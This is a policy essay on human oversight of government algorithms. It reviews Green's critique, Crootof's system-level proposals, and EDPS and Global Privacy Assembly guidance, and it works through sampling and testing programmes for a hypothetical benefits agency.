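In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found none that required anyone to test, before launch, how people would work with the algorithm. Of the 41, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned controversial American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

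Green's first criticism of policies that require human oversight is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. His second criticism is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable and shifts blame to the staff who operate them. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them.

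He proposes two stages before an agency may use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm, and many critics would include predictive policing among them. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show through experiments that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. The experiments would normally start with members of the public in a laboratory and move on to the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency must also plan how to monitor oversight after launch.

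In the second stage, the agency must publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

Green would assume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. His survey doesn't establish this, because it covers the text of policies, not how overseers perform. His evidence on performance comes from other studies, and he acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. The burden of proof still belongs with the agency, because results differ so much between workplaces that nobody can assume oversight will work in a new one.

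A stronger objection is that Green's rule favours whatever the agency does now. If officials alone make 800 errors and the software would make 500, the agency can keep its current process without proving anything, while every month spent on experiments delays the improvement. The agency should therefore test its existing process alongside the new one, and it has reason to hurry if the existing one turns out to be much worse.

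Public approval also can't replace the experiments. A good presentation might persuade a council to approve a system that doesn't work, and a council might also reject one that does. The council's vote is better evidence of whether people accept the system's purpose and its remaining errors.

### Regulating more than the reviewer

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole human-machine system instead of just adding a person to it. A confusing screen, a heavy workload, or an employer who wants both speed and safety often contributes to an operator's mistake. American regulators already address such causes in some fields. Since the Three Mile Island accident, some applicants to build nuclear reactors have had to submit a control room design that reflects current research on how people work with machines. The regulator's guidelines for reviewing these designs are 563 pages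 long. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the design and labelling let the intended users operate the device effectively.

The rule on medical devices is close to Green's test before launch, so the two proposals are compatible. Crootof and colleagues differ more from Green in what they expect to happen after a bad result. They look mainly to better design, training and organisation, and take no position on whether a person or a machine should make a given decision. Green doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem, and expects agencies to give up some systems.

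Crootof and colleagues also criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for splitting duties between developers and users, leaving nobody responsible for the combination. The final Act gives deployers more duties, but the split remains. A test using the software company's real screen at the agency's real pace would cover both parts together.

### Should small organisations do less?

Uncertainty about what the law requires is hardest on small businesses, which rarely have a compliance department. Langer and colleagues warn that this uncertainty could discourage them from using AI at all.

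Small organisations may also make too few decisions to estimate the detection rate quickly. Suppose a town decides 500 benefit claims a year and its software gets 5 percent of them, or 25, wrong. Investigators would have to reopen every claim for two and a half years to collect the 62 errors needed for a reasonable estimate.

But a family whose claim is wrongly refused loses as much in a small town as in a city. The EDPS ties the amount of oversight to the risk for individuals and society, which seems fairer than tying it to the size of the organisation. Small organisations could meet a demanding standard by sharing the work. If 20 towns use the same software, investigators can reopen 62 claims in each, or 1,240 in all, and expect to find about 62 errors in total. At an hour per claim, each town pays for 62 hours.

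The result would describe the group and not any one town, where investigators would find only about three errors. Each town would still need a short inspection of what varies locally, such as workload and whether managers discourage overrides.

### What data protection authorities recommend

The Global Privacy Assembly, a body of data protection authorities from many countries, adopted its resolution on human oversight in September 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution urges organisations to give overseers real control, a clear role, relevant expertise, enough time, and a chance to act before a decision affects anyone. It also urges them to test their oversight process regularly and look for patterns in the decisions overseers reject and in the errors that remain after review.

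It recommends that overseers document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output. This helps developers find faults, but it could also discourage overseers from disagreeing with the system, as with the Home Office's immigration tool.

The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it isn't a formal test of compliance. Many of its items call for measurement. For example, an institution should track error detection and override rates, test how well staff decide without the software, analyse a sample of its logs, and have an independent third party audit the system, including the people who operate it.

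This usefully combines a checklist with tests, but an institution could tick the box for tracking its detection rate even if the rate was 5 percent. Anyone who reads a completed checklist should ask for the figures behind it.

The EDPS gives sampling 10 percent of logs as an example. In an agency with 10,000 claims, that sample would contain about 50 errors, which is enough for a rough estimate, but in the town with 500 claims it would contain only two or three. An organisation should work out how many errors it needs to find and set its sample size accordingly.

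### Diligent reviewers and bad results

The Global Privacy Assembly's advice to judge overseers on their diligence, not on the outcome of the decision, protects them from being blamed for bad luck. It also protects claimants for whom the automated recommendation was right, because reviewers who expect punishment for every missed error have a reason to override whenever they feel unsure.

A diligent reviewer can still do harm. Suppose one reviewer reads every file and ends up with 100 more errors than the software would have made alone. Another approves the software's recommendations on 50 claims in ten seconds, and all 50 happen to be right. It would be fair to discipline the second reviewer and not the first. But the agency also has to change what the first reviewer does, and it would have no reason to if it rated reviewers only on diligence.

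The resolution avoids this problem by separately directing organisations to evaluate outcomes. The agency can then assess the overseer on how diligently they work, and use the results to assess the review process.

Diligence is also hard to observe, so managers who rate it may reward people for looking busy. A long record of results can help, because bad luck can't plausibly explain why one reviewer catches 5 of 62 planted errors when most colleagues catch about 40. The agency should find out the reason before it blames anyone, because the reviewer may never have had access to the payslips.

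### How to measure results without a scapegoat

M.C. Elish compares the operator who takes the blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology and the people who chose it from blame.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer were subject to discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't decided to buy the system.

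The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after a failure, which means asking what went wrong and why until the underlying problem is clear. In the benefits office, a reviewer might have approved a wrongful refusal because a manager's quota of 200 claims a day left two minutes for the file. If the manager set that quota because the office had budgeted for the software to replace half the staff, retraining the reviewer would change neither the quota nor the budget.

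An agency can measure most of what it needs without naming anyone. To estimate the detection rate or the value added, investigators need to know which claims reviewers overrode, but not who overrode them. They can replace names with codes, give managers only the figures for the whole team, and show each reviewer their own results. This works badly in a team of two. It also keeps managers from learning who the best reviewers are, which matters if only a few people improve on the software. Investigators could reduce this problem by asking the best reviewers how they work and sharing their methods anonymously.

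The agency should announce any exceptions in advance. One exception might let investigators give a manager the name of someone who has approved hundreds of claims without opening the files.

Measurement can also turn into surveillance of staff. The EDPS checklist includes operators' reaction times and the speed and accuracy of their responses to simulated errors, and software could also record every click. These records are personal data, and managers can use them to demand faster work, as Cigna's managers did with monthly scorecards. An agency can limit this risk by recording detailed activity for only a few weeks a year, deleting the records after analysis, and agreeing with staff that nobody will use them to set pay or quotas.

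### A programme for the benefits agency

Suppose that the agency handles 10,000 claims every six months and has the same goal as before, at most 120 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful payments. A proportionate programme could look like this:

| When | What the agency does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Publishes the goal and asks an elected body to approve it | No approval, no purchase |
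| Before launch | Inspects the override, the files, the workload and the incentives | The agency fixes any fault before it goes on |
| Before launch | Has reviewers decide 1,240 closed claims with the software's recommendations | The agency redesigns the review if it clearly misses the goal |
| Every month | Checks overrides in each direction, approvals of unopened files, and claims per reviewer | Investigators look into any unexplained change |
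| Every six months | Reopens 300 random refusals and 100 overrides that led to payment | 28 or more wrongful refusals trigger a new trial |
| After each update | Runs the new software on the 1,240 closed claims | A changed error rate triggers a new trial |
| Every two years | Brings in an outside auditor, who draws a separate sample | The agency publishes the result |

For the trial, investigators first establish the right answer to each closed claim, which takes about 1,240 hours. The reviewers then need only about six working days in total. Green would start with members of the public, but benefit rules take a long time to learn, so the agency could reasonably start with its officials instead.

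About 62 of the recommendations would be wrong, and about 37 of those would be wrongful refusals. With so few, the trial could show that reviewers catch far less than the required 60 percent, but it couldn't distinguish 55 percent from 65. Reviewers who know they are in a trial will probably also try harder than usual. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, and the agency has to keep checking after launch.

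In the six-monthly check, a review that just meets the goal would leave about 1,820 refusals, 120 of them wrongful, so a sample of 300 should contain about 20 wrongful refusals. Fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain 28 or more by chance. If the review had stopped correcting anything, investigators would expect to find 45 and would almost certainly notice. But if 180 wrongful refusals remained, they would miss the problem about two times in five. Appeals and monthly logs might reveal it sooner.

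Reopening 400 claims takes about 400 hours, as long as the reviewers spend on all 10,000 claims at 200 a day. That is a lot of staff time for a small agency to spend on a check. An agency with 100,000 claims could reopen the same number and get a similarly precise error rate in a tenth of the time its reviewers spend on their claims.

After an update, the agency can save money by running the new version on the closed claims without involving any staff. It has to keep these claims from the developer, who could otherwise tune the software to them. If the number of wrong recommendations falls from 62 to 12, the agency should repeat the trial, because the same reviewers may now do harm. It should also repeat the trial after replacing much of the team or changing the quota.

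The investigators shouldn't report to the reviewers' manager. The outside auditor should choose which claims to reopen, because an agency that chooses them itself can pick easy ones.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a week-long research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring a system's performance with and without oversight, along with the costs. They also note that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, so no auditor can decide whether 120 wrongful refusals are acceptable. This supports Green's proposal for public approval, because an elected body has more right to make that judgement than a software company or an investigator.

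### When nobody can review every case

Some systems make too many decisions, too quickly, for a person to look at each one. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests that organisations then consider alternatives, such as analysing samples. Suppose the agency's software adjusts a million payments overnight and cuts 10,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten cuts. The agency would do better to check 500 cuts and 500 other payments, and weight the results when estimating the overall error rate.

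If investigators find no errors in *n* random cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 1,000 cases without errors, that upper limit is about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 wrong payments in a million.

Sampling also helps people outside the sample only later, if the agency finds a fault and corrects it. The resolution therefore suggests that systems flag decisions above a certain level of risk for a person to handle before they take effect. For example, the agency could hold back any cut of more than a third until an official has looked at it. Decisions outside the sample are still made without a human, so in the EU those with significant effects would still need a legal basis as solely automated decisions.

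### What to do when the review fails

A bad result can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the reviewers | They miss errors that colleagues catch with the same files and time | Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it |
| Redesign the review | They lack time, information or a usable screen | The new process needs its own test |
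| Narrow the reviewer's role | Their overrides help with some claims and do harm with others | Nobody reviews the remaining claims |
| Restrict the system | It fails on a group of claims that staff can identify | Officials have to decide those claims, and make mistakes too |
| Remove the reviewer | Overrides still do harm after a redesign, and the software does well alone | It may be unlawful |
| Stop using the system | It needs constant correction, or its purpose is unacceptable | The old process may produce more errors |

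Retraining won't help if the reviewers already know what to look for but lack the time or records to find it. It is still tempting because it is cheap and doesn't require anyone senior to admit a mistake. To find out whether time or records are the problem, the agency can give a few reviewers more time and the wage records, then check whether they catch more errors.

Narrowing the reviewers' role can reduce errors. Suppose they override 400 recommendations and half of the overrides are correct, so the agency still makes 500 errors. They are right in 180 of the 200 overrides that turn refusals into payments, but in only 20 of the 200 that turn payments into refusals. If the agency lets them handle only recommended refusals, total errors fall to 340 and wrongful refusals fall from 300 to 120, although the 220 wrongful payments would still be slightly over the limit. The reviewers might do even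 better than this, because they would have 2,000 files to read instead of 10,000, or about 12 minutes for each instead of less than two and a half.

The agency can narrow what the software does in the same way. Gaube and colleagues describe a medical example in which a committee limits an AI tool to certain patients and a clinical lead suspends it for conditions where it performs badly. If the benefits software misreads foreign payslips, officials could take over all claims that include one until the developer fixes the fault.

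Green and the EDPS agree that oversight can't make up for a bad system. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm isn't ready for use. This is convincing as a general rule, but the agency should still compare the system with the alternative. Software that is wrong on 5 percent of claims may need a lot of correction and still be better than officials who are wrong on 8 percent.

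Some systems should be scrapped even if their reviewers are excellent. Green points out that better oversight can't fix an algorithm that violates human rights, and might make the algorithm harder to remove by making it look respectable.

### Why the agency may have to keep the reviewer

In the earlier example, the software makes 500 errors on its own and 600 with a reviewer, while the agency's officials would make 800 without the software. If redesigning the review doesn't help, the agency would make the fewest errors by removing the reviewer, but it may not be allowed to do that in the EU.

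Article 22 of the GDPR and, once it applies, the AI Act's duty to assign overseers are obstacles to removing the reviewer permanently, just as they are to running a trial without review. Neither law has an exemption for cases where the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. This makes some sense because the laws also serve other purposes, such as giving people someone who can hear their side and be answerable for the result.

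The agency can't solve the problem by keeping the reviewer but forbidding overrides. A court could treat such a review as a token gesture and the decisions as solely automated, and the agency would still be paying for the reviewer.

The agency could instead require a second official to confirm each override. The EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person for decisions with serious effects, and a formal way to settle disagreements. People could still change any decision, but a single reviewer's mistake would be less likely to affect a claimant. The agency would have to test whether the second official catches bad overrides or approves them without checking.

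Lawmakers have more options. They could authorise the software to approve claims by itself and leave every refusal to an official, with safeguards for claimants. They could also decide that having a human make the decision is worth 100 extra errors in every 10,000 claims. Crootof and colleagues consider it debatable whether to give up accuracy for dignity, and are more critical of giving it up just to have someone to blame. If the agency publishes the figure, lawmakers can at least debate this knowing how many extra errors the reviewer causes.
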